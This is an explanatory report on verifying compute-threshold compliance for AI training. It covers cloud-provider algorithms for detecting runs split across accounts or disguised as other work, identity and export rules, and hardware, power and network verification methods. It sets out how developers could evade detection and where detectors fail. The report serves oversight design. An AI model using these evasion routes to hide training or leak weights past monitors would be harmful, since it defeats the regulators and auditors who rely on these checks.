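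The right way to convert chip-hours into a single unit depends on what the total is for. At 16-bit peak speeds, an hour on an Ironwood chip equals about 2.3 hours on an H100, so a thousand hours on each would make about 3,300 H100-equivalent hours. That conversion works for a threshold because it preserves the number of operations at a given utilisation. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the unit as "quality-adjusted" GPU-hours. If the adjustment also reflected a chip's memory or network speed, the total might measure research capacity better, but an auditor could no longer convert it directly into FLOP.

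The log would also cover some work that simpler accounts miss. Each entry for inference (running a finished or partly trained model) would record whether the output feeds into training. Synthetic data and the answers used in reinforcement learning are often generated in separate jobs, and this record would help an auditor find the compute behind them. Research entries would link to any other workloads they started.

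However, the proposed entry for research work has no field for the model being trained. An auditor may be able to identify the model from the code and datasets, but could add up the sample run's three allocations much more easily if each entry named the checkpoint the job loaded and those it saved. The proposed classification wouldn't help, because it would count all three allocations as capabilities research, along with every unrelated experiment.

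A log this detailed is sensitive because it would include a company's code and datasets, and transcripts of customers' conversations unless the company had agreed not to keep them. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* makes the general point that each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information. In 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed over how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow, partly because inspections were also opportunities for spying. The Soviet Union offered three a year, the United States wanted seven, and the two governments ended up leaving underground tests out of that year's treaty. An agreement on AI could require data centres to produce usage logs, but the parties would have to settle how much of each log to hand over.

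### Errors under pressure

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong reason to get around limits on research. Two of their main concerns are work on computers outside the company's log and the misclassification of capabilities research. Both can happen without an outright lie, for example when a team that is short of compute interprets an ambiguous category in its own favour. They also warn of deception by executives, and of staff who conceal work from their own leadership.

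One of the proposed checks would work fairly well against splitting a training run into smaller projects. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it does not class as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a mislabelled training run took up 5% of that compute, 30 independent draws would include it about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30). Dividing the run into ten projects would not reduce the chance of drawing at least one of them. But the auditor would still have to recognise a tenth of a training run from the company's own description.

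They also want false disclosures to have consequences. They suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. The chief executive and board would then have good reason to check the numbers themselves.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. This is their estimate for a proposed system, and they say in the blog version that they aren't very confident in any given detail. The 6% applies to the company's overall compute allocation, so it isn't a margin of error for the training compute of a particular model.

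A company with 100,000 accelerators of the kind used in the sample run has 876 million accelerator-hours a year. If 6% of those hours were in the wrong category, the error would be about 53 million hours, enough for more than four runs the size of the sample. A disclosure could therefore be accurate enough to show that a company had halved its research, yet still miss a model well over the EU threshold.

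Even that margin depends on knowing about all the hardware. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's task into confirming that the compute the auditor can see matches the company's claims and confirming that there is no other compute. Better job logs help only with the first. The second requires an inventory of all the chips, which the company's scheduler can't provide if some aren't connected to it.

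Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS already requires certain approved data centres abroad to keep inventories and report twice a year, although its general record-keeping rules don't require inventories. An inventory should change little even when jobs move constantly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the sample run would need about six replacements among its 8,192 accelerators in 60 days.

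## Can parts of a run be linked across accounts and providers?

If one provider had hosted all three of the sample run's allocations for one customer, it could add them up from its own logs. But if the developer had rented from three providers, none of them would see more than the third allocation's 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Better logs or a chip inventory would not reveal the total, because all three logs could already be complete and every chip-hour accounted for. To calculate the total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, someone would have to know that the three accounts belonged to the same developer and that the three jobs trained the same model.

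### What a cloud provider can contribute

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Governments already rely on airlines to verify passengers' identities and on banks to keep records that help stop money laundering. A cloud provider would secure the models on its hardware, keep records of each customer's use, verify what customers say about themselves and their work, and sometimes cut off customers who break the rules.

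Record keeping and verification matter most for adding up the compute used in a run. The paper argues that a provider's billing and technical data can establish a workload's type, such as large-scale training, and how much compute it used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider can't currently check more detailed properties, such as the kind of training data used.

Many leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud company. The paper proposes applying the same duties to a company's internal use. That would at least create a record, though a company that checks its own work has less reason to find a problem.

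### Three forms of compute structuring

Seferis and Fist group the possible forms of compute structuring into three:

- Successive parts. As in the sample run, each job continues from the previous one's checkpoint. The jobs may run under different accounts or at different providers.
- Parallel parts. Several jobs train copies of the model at the same time, on different accounts or providers, and periodically exchange updates.
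- Masking. The customer makes a training job look like something else, such as serving a finished model or simulating the weather.

Splitting a run into successive or parallel parts conceals its total compute, though each part may still be recognisable as training. Masking conceals that the workload is training, and a developer could combine it with splitting.

According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), low-communication training makes parallel splitting "significantly more feasible than before", but it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

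### What the detection method assumes

Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect all three forms if five assumptions hold:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record each workload's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large workloads and their owners to each other or to a central regulator.
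5. Developers want to finish training within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

Providers already collect most of the data. The number of providers that could host a run depends on the threshold. Frontier models cost around $100 million to train when Seferis and Fist were writing, but a run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 2,900 of the sample run's accelerators for 100 days. Considerably more than ten providers could probably host a run of that size.

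Sharing reports is the assumption furthest from current practice. Seferis and Fist describe it as only partially implemented. They expect little technical difficulty, because few providers would have to take part and those providers could use customer identifiers instead of legal names. Getting the United States, the EU and China to agree on a procedure would be harder, though providers might be willing to start voluntarily.

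The method aims to make an undeclared run take at least three years, not to make it impossible. By the time it finished, the model would be well behind the state of the art, and regulators would have had time to respond.

### Sorting the workloads

The first of the paper's two algorithms classifies individual workloads by total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth of the links between machines, with a separate threshold for each.

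| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Training | The customer declares it as training, or all three measurements reach their thresholds |
| Potentially training | One or two measurements reach their thresholds |
| Non-training | None does |

A job that the customer declares as training goes straight into the top category, but declaring it as something else doesn't make its label less strict.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting this first filter at 10^24. The larger run, at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, has three allocations ranging from 2.1 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^25. A filter at the legal threshold would miss all three on total compute, while a filter at 10^24 keeps them all to be added up. A run of 10^26 would have to be split into more than 100 parts for every part to fall below the lower filter, and even then a part would stay on the list if its speed or bandwidth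 was high enough.

Applying the same ratio to the EU threshold would put the filter at 10^23 operations, about what 100 of the sample run's accelerators perform in a month. Many ordinary workloads would exceed it.

Seferis and Fist argue that masking can't defeat this test because a job must still perform the training operations, so any fake activity a customer adds can only raise the measurements. The argument is convincing for total compute and speed, because the provider knows how many accelerators it supplied and for how long. It is weaker for bandwidth, because low-communication training needs less bandwidth between groups of chips.

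### Adding them up

The second algorithm takes one customer's identity and a list of that customer's workloads, including any that are due to run later. It works as follows:

1. Discard the workloads labelled non-training.
2. Add up the compute of workloads that follow one another.
3. Add up the compute of workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. Combine the two kinds of group, in case someone split a run in both ways.
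5. Mark the customer for inspection if any group's total is too large or its speed too high.

The test for each group is:

**inspect if Σ C_i ≥ C_legal, or if (Σ C_i) ÷ t ≥ R**

Here C_i is the compute of each workload in the group, C_legal is the legal threshold, t is the group's total duration and R is a speed limit.

If one customer performed the whole of the larger run at one provider, the sum would be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the algorithm would flag the customer for inspection. However, it would also flag a customer that trained two unrelated models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP one after the other, because it adds up successive workloads without testing whether they share any weights. An inspector would need the checkpoints to distinguish the two cases.

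#### The speed limit

Seferis and Fist would set R low enough that training a frontier model took at least three or four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so R would be roughly that. At that speed, the larger run would take almost five years.

The limit is useful because cutting a run into successive parts doesn't slow the parts down. At 40% utilisation, the larger run works at 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s during its first and third allocations and 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s during its second. Both rates are more than 20 times the limit. If three different providers hosted the allocations, each could flag its own part without knowing about the others.

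But a lot of legitimate work also runs this fast. About 2,600 of the sample run's accelerators reach the limit at 40% utilisation, even if they run for only an afternoon. A company using a few thousand accelerators to answer customers' questions would reach it too. With a legal threshold of 10^25, about 260 accelerators would reach the equivalent limit.

#### Traffic between parallel parts

Parts of a run that execute in parallel are harder to detect by their speed, because each provider sees only a share of the run's operations per second. The method therefore has to detect the data that the parts exchange. Seferis and Fist suggest setting a limit on this data by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety.

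The sample model has 200 billion weights, which take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. If training takes a million steps, groups that exchange a full set of updates at every step would each send about 4 × 10^8 gigabytes over the run. If they exchange updates only every 500 steps, each would send about 8 × 10^5 gigabytes. This low-communication run would exceed a limit set at a thousandth of the first figure, or 4 × 10^5 gigabytes, by only a factor of two. It would stay under a limit set at a hundredth of the first figure, or 4 × 10^6 gigabytes.

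Seferis and Fist give other reasons for confidence. A training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so any large transfer is suspicious, and updates would leave at regular intervals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, however, says developers could probably disguise this pattern, and predicts that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. A provider can measure how much data leaves its building and where it goes, but it can't see what the job at the other end is doing.

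Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if the parts of a run can train while exchanging almost no data. They say nobody has shown that this works for frontier models, but they want governments to follow the research closely. They also say that providers might eventually need hardware that can attest to what it ran.

The low-communication experiments cited in that reply involved models of up to a billion weights, but Covenant-72B has since reached 72 billion. This is evidence that parallel splitting works for larger models. However, the participants still exchanged updates throughout training, so it provides little evidence about parts that hardly communicate.

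### When the customers are different

The algorithm as printed takes one customer's identity, so it can't connect different customers by itself. The table applies this to the larger run.

| Who rents the accelerators | Largest total in one customer's record at one provider (FLOP) | What would connect the parts |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, one provider | 1.6 × 10^26 | The provider's own logs |
| One customer, three providers | 8.5 × 10^25 | Shared reports that identify the customer consistently |
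| Three subsidiaries of one company, three providers | 8.5 × 10^25 | Shared reports and ownership records |
| Three unrelated companies that pass on a checkpoint | 8.5 × 10^25 | The model's lineage |

Replacing names with identifiers would protect customers' privacy, but reports from different providers could be added up only if the providers shared a common system of identifiers. If each provider assigned its own, a developer that used three providers would look like three customers. Someone, probably a regulator, would have to match legal identities across providers before replacing them with identifiers.

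Shell companies make that matching harder. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that customers can use them to conceal their ultimate owners. It recommends a mechanism for providers to share information so they can recognise a customer who splits compute purchases among them. It also suggests that a government enforcement team could investigate companies and carry out spot checks.

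None of this helps much if the companies really are unrelated. Shared reports could show that three customers were each training a large model, but not that the second had bought the first one's checkpoint. The speed limit is more useful because it would trigger a separate inspection of each company, and an inspector could ask where the starting weights came from.

A broader objection is that governments can't control this kind of computing at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. That seems right for small workloads, which can run almost anywhere, but less convincing for the larger run, which needs up to 81,920 accelerators at once, because few companies can supply that many. The objection would be stronger if thresholds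 fell or developers could usefully divide a run among many small suppliers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends registering clusters above certain compute or memory thresholds.

### Telling training from other work

Seferis and Fist rely entirely on argument. They didn't run either algorithm on real cloud records, and they note that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. So nobody knows how many split runs the method would catch or how many innocent customers it would flag.

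They accept many false alarms because they consider missing a dangerous training run worse than some unnecessary inspections. They also expect the burden to be modest because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. That is plausible while only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP. But the speed limit would also flag companies that merely run large models, and an inspection may expose their code or their customers' data.

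A provider could reduce the number of inspections by checking whether a flagged job is training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable workload classification that preserves customers' privacy as an unsolved problem. Several groups have since tried to classify workloads from physical measurements.

Training has a physical signature partly because it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens, as the chips must also calculate corrections to the weights. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables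 and sampled the current ten million times a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of training in the power use of a whole data centre. Chips training together draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. The detector follows this cycle even when its speed changes.

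| Study | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings from one Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of five-minute windows detected, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

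In the two chip-level studies, the figures for the hardest disguises come from classifiers trained on other disguises but not on the one being tested. Detection was much better when classifiers had trained on examples of the tested disguise, reaching 100% in Rahman and Tajdari's study. Their classifier also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, which is encouraging because large runs always use several chips.

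The current probe has some independent support. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a replica of the classifier by Gargiulo and Kulp, fitted to 300 new recordings. The replica achieved an F1 score of 0.933, close to the original's 0.955. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

The conditions in these tests are still very different from those of a frontier run on tens of thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger their detector. At a 3.1% error rate, a provider that checked 10,000 jobs that weren't training would wrongly flag about 310, so it would make more sense to use the classifier only on jobs that the size and speed tests had already picked out.

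That order gives customers a reason to disguise their work. Under the original algorithm, a disguise achieves little, because a large job gets an inspection whatever it looks like. If the provider uses a classifier to dismiss some of those jobs, a well-disguised training run may be among them. Rahman and Tajdari say that the defence against structuring fails if customers can disguise training as other work. That claim is too strong for the algorithm as printed, which relies on size, speed and bandwidth, but fair for a version with fewer inspections.

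Disguising a run makes training less efficient, however. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by between 28% and 69%. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model. If the same increase applied to the sample run, its total would rise from 1.6 × 10^25 to between 3.1 × 10^25 and 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, putting it much further over the EU threshold.

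Telemetry also suits the cloud better than a company's own data centre, because a customer who rents chips usually doesn't control the software that reads the counters. But even with a perfect classifier, each provider would learn only that its own job was training, not that jobs at two other providers had trained the same model.

### Rules on customer identity

American law doesn't yet provide the general system of identity checks and shared reports that the method needs. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the cloud-customer rule that the 2023 executive order had called for. Besides the reports on large training runs, the rule would have required American providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records on them, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025, in its entry *AI Cloud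 KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The digital-rights group CDT, in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, objected that providers would have to demand documents even from American users to confirm they weren't foreign. It also argued that the Stored Communications Act prohibits providers from disclosing some of the required customer information without a subpoena or other legal process. A system of shared workload reports could face the same problem. Replacing names with identifiers might help, but the government would need the real identities at some point to match customers across providers.

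Export controls have gone further. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires recipients of certain chips in China to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad, which set the limit of about 760 H100s for Chinese companies, also requires checks on who owns the customer. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

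The November rule deals with some of the identity problems in compute structuring. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule covers both affiliates whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country and customers that train models for restricted companies. Data centres may therefore need to know their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Exporters must obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says they must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a red flag.

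The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that one provider runs together would probably qualify. It is much less clear whether sites run by competing providers would qualify just because the same customer had an account with each. The law firm encourages companies to submit comments on how the aggregation works, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

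The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules. The agency had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access.

Even if the rule survives, it doesn't create a register of training jobs. If an American or European developer rented from three providers for the sample run, the rule would give the providers no reason to compare records.

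## Can an auditor check the total without trusting the operator's records?

An operator could conceal part of the sample run by leaving it out of both the scheduler log and the bills, and a provisioning audit of the kind Avellar and Grunewald propose would find that the two agree. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator needs evidence that is hard for the operator to alter, such as signatures from the chips, measurements of power and network traffic, or the trained weights themselves. Researchers have proposed ways to collect all of these, but most exist only as designs, simulations or small experiments.

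### Accuracy and completeness

An auditor has to test whether the operator described its declared work accurately and whether it declared all of its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises its survey of verification methods around this distinction. It divides the second test, completeness, into accounting for all the work in known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones, which depends largely on tracking chips.

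An accurate declaration can still be incomplete. Suppose the operator declared the sample run's first two allocations and left out the third. Every declared job would pass inspection, and the declared total would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, under the EU threshold. If the operator left out the second allocation instead, an auditor might notice that the third started from weights that no declared job had produced. But no later job depends on the third allocation, so only a check for completeness would reveal that it was missing.

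Changing allocations make that check harder. If the same 8,192 chips worked on one job for 60 days, an auditor could examine any of them on any day and expect to find that job. On a reconfigurable system, a chip may work for several customers, wait as a spare and be repaired in the same period, so the auditor needs an explanation for each stretch of its time. Accounting for the 2.0 million accelerator-hours that the sample run does not use in a pod of 9,216 accelerators could take thousands of such explanations.

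### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Any complete layer could verify compliance on its own, and several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses. The table combines their assessment with ratings from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which in April 2026 graded 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative.

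| Layer | Evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what a chip is and what it ran | Requires R&D for use against a determined operator |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or fingerprints of it | Monitoring processors attached to chips require R&D |
| Analogue sensors | Power or current, combined with re-running some of the work | Coarse power monitoring is deployable; proof of training requires R&D |
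| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to implement |
| Interviews | Staff's answers, compared for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Has precedents |

Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent the three technical layers until there is substantial progress on the open problems listed in their report. The report is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

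The three layers that rely on people are probably the least affected by reconfigurable hardware. An engineer who worked on the sample model would know that three bookings produced it, even if the bookings shared no chips. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Physical inspections are also ready to use now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. An inspector can count the chips in a building but needs other evidence to establish what those chips ran last month.

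The effect of regrouping on the technical methods is mostly a matter of inference, since the experiments so far involve single chips or simulations.

### Signatures and counters on the chip

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what it is or what it ran. Nvidia's H100 already has a form of it:

1. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in control software, has a valid signature.
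3. The chip produces a signed report on its state.
4. A secure area of the host machine's processor checks the report.

To support a compute threshold, the signed records would also have to show how many operations the chip performed and for which model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of attestation as requiring R&D. It also says that GPU attestation doesn't yet work for jobs that use several GPUs, though its source for this dates from April 2025 and reports that Nvidia had suggested adding the feature in its next generation.

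The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links, but they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a dishonest operator. A more secure counter would need new hardware. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

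An auditor could add up the operation counters inside every chip in a building to get an upper limit on the training compute performed there, without using the scheduler's log. Rewiring wouldn't affect the counters, so each accelerator in the sample run's third allocation would record about 10^21 operations whichever chips it was connected to. The auditor would have to include chips sent out for repair, and would need other evidence to divide the total between models.

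### Guarantee processors and compute accounting

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a second processor to each AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and everything else, where it could monitor all data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure would hold both. If someone tried to open it, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything.

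The processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work, recording its inputs, outputs and number of operations. When another chip used the output, the receipt would go with it. The processors could then trace the receipts back to the random weights at the start of training and add up all the operations that contributed to the final model, counting each piece of work once.

The receipts for the sample run would add up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator could then issue a simpler receipt stating only that training the model took less than 10^26 FLOP, which would be enough to show that it was under California's threshold.

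Receipts follow the model's lineage, so it wouldn't matter that the third allocation ran on different chips. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that if data took a lot of compute to create, an operator could still present it as an ordinary input with no compute behind it. They consider this an open problem but think it is probably solvable.

To prove that nothing is missing, an operator would use compute accounting. It would produce receipts for all its work and show that they account for the full capacity of its chips:

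**unexplained compute = total capacity − declared work − capacity shown to be idle**

Checking the total against the chips' capacity is hard because no job reaches their peak speed. A pod of 9,216 of the sample run's accelerators could perform 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days at peak. The sample run takes up 85% of the pod's time but performs only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the pod's capacity. Most of the difference, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, arises during the run itself, because its chips work at 40% of peak. An auditor with only a list of jobs would have to judge whether an honest job of that kind could have run faster. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. A guarantee processor would help by recording the operations each chip performed.

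Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they expect strong physical security and good verification software to take several years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years, then fit to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the approach as requiring R&D and notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its data passes through another processor.

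An early version might also miss traffic on reconfigurable hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest using a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers. That could work where all data leaving a server passes through its network card. But in a TPU pod, a monitor on the network card would miss the direct links within each slice, which carry most of a job's communication. The full design wouldn't have this gap, but whenever the switches changed a connection, the two devices at its ends would have to verify each other.

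### Re-running samples of the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, starts from the weights instead. It would be very hard to produce a given set of weights except by doing the training that led to them, so an inspector who finds weights on a chip can ask the operator to show where they came from. The procedure has five steps:

1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses a chip and copies the part of the model in its memory to the operator's storage.
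2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes, and stores it where the operator can't alter it.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator supplies the matching transcript, and the two sides verify that this training would have produced those weights.

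Repeating all the training would take as much compute as the original and could expose trade secrets. It also wouldn't reproduce the weights exactly, because of small differences in how hardware calculates. Instead, an auditor can practically re-run only short stretches between checkpoints. Re-running 1% of the sample run would take 1,000 of its accelerators just under five days.

Inspectors would need to examine only a few of a single company's chips. Shavit calculates that if an operator owned 100,000 H100s, inspecting 771 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. This assumes that each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average. This chance applies to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot saved before a run crosses the threshold doesn't show a violation.

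Moving a job between chips should make this method more effective. The sample run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 38, so any snapshot saved in the remaining 22 days would contain weights from above the threshold. At Shavit's snapshot rate, about 7,300 of the 8,192 chips would save at least one in that time. If the scheduler moved the job to entirely different chips halfway through those 22 days, about 10,900 chips would hold at least one. If the operator had 100,000 chips, an auditor would then need about 20 random inspections, rather than about 30, for a 90% chance of finding such a snapshot.

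A run is harder to repeat when its chip allocation changes. Each allocation may divide the weights differently among its chips, so the transcript must record which chip held which part and when. How the chips are grouped can also change the order in which they add numbers, which slightly changes the result. For a run that changes size as often as Gemini 2.5's did, inspectors would probably do best to re-run stretches when the number of chips stayed constant.

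Later work has clarified the method's requirements but has not removed them. Scher and Thiergart say re-running would need a data centre that all parties trusted not to leak the model, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add the problem of detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates proof of training as requiring research and development.

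*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a finished model already gives identical results on many systems if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. It also reports that DeepSeek has released software intended to achieve this in a production model with little slowdown. Exact reproduction is harder for training across thousands of chips.

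### Measuring power

Re-running declared work can show that it took place, but the chips may also have done other work. Baker and colleagues therefore pair re-running with power meters or other sensors outside the chip, which could reveal whether the declared work accounts for all the chip's activity.

A power meter alone is a weak check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at peak speed in the declared number format. The worst case, based on measurements on Nvidia A100s, was 1.16. It exceeds one because chips perform more operations per second in some formats than in others. Several further restrictions, including letting the auditor re-run the declared work under observed conditions, reduced the figure to 0.059.

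If those fractions held for the 9,216-accelerator pod over 60 days, up to 5.5 × 10^25 operations could be hidden in the worst case, more than five times the EU threshold, and up to 2.8 × 10^24 in the restricted case, well under it. The restriction is a large improvement, but an operator near a threshold could still cross it without the meter showing anything. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips, so measurements on a whole pod might give quite different fractions.

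A sensor can also check the type of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the monitor learned the pattern of a chip's electrical current during permitted work, without any examples of training, and flagged anything different. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 training episodes hidden within other work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

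The monitor depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. If the recording left out a permitted activity, the monitor would usually raise constant alarms, which would reveal the mistake. But if the operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss training and give no sign that it had failed. Regrouping the chips might add false alarms, because a chip's current depends partly on how long it waits for other chips. An operator that often changed the size of its jobs might need recordings for many arrangements, and an experiment on one GPU can't show how many.

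### Recording traffic at the outside link

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a gateway device on every outside connection. Data would pass through it as follows:

1. The device replaces parts of each packet's address and control information that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
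2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only those to the auditor.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The auditor later picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. A secure facility re-runs the declared work and checks that it produces the same data and hash.

If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

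Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Optical splitters send each side a copy of the light in the fibre, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the auditor, and the auditor can confirm that nobody altered the hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs.

The paper's prototype, a Python simulation, handled about 39 megabits per second. In the paper's example, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs sends out about 320,000 megabits per second. Existing network equipment can process data much faster than the simulation, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the complete design. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

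Storage looks affordable. The operator would keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. At the same price per petabyte, drives for the auditor's 200 petabytes of hashes would cost another €3.6 million. These estimates are deliberately high because they assume a separate packet and hash for every token the models produce. Grouping or compressing the data could reduce them by orders of magnitude.

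The main remaining weakness is that small variations in a model's answers could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making answers exactly reproducible would remove most of this weakness.

The device's location matters more for adding up training compute. From there, it can't count operations or detect a job changing from 8,192 chips to 6,144 inside the building. The whole sample run could happen behind the device, with little besides the training data passing through it. Cankaya and colleagues say the device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, and they leave taps on the internal network to later work.

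A tap on the fibre between a cube and an optical switch would keep recording that cube's traffic after the cubes were regrouped, but the auditor would need the switch settings to know which cube was at the other end. The tap would also miss data passing over the copper cables within each cube.

The outside link becomes more useful when a run moves between data centres. The sample model's 400 gigabytes of weights would have to pass through the recorders at both sites. If both recorders hashed the transfer separately and in the same way, they would produce the same fingerprints, and an auditor could connect allocations at the two providers without seeing the model. The match would fail if the file changed on the way, and both providers would have to install the recorder. The recorders would also capture the updates exchanged in low-communication training. However, Cankaya and colleagues designed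 the system for traffic from customers using finished models, so it would need testing on training traffic.

### Limits on which chips may connect

An agreement could prevent large jobs by restricting connections between chips instead of measuring work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to anything else. The group could run a model that answers customers' questions, but it couldn't efficiently exchange training updates with other groups. At the sample run's speed per chip, one group would take about six years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

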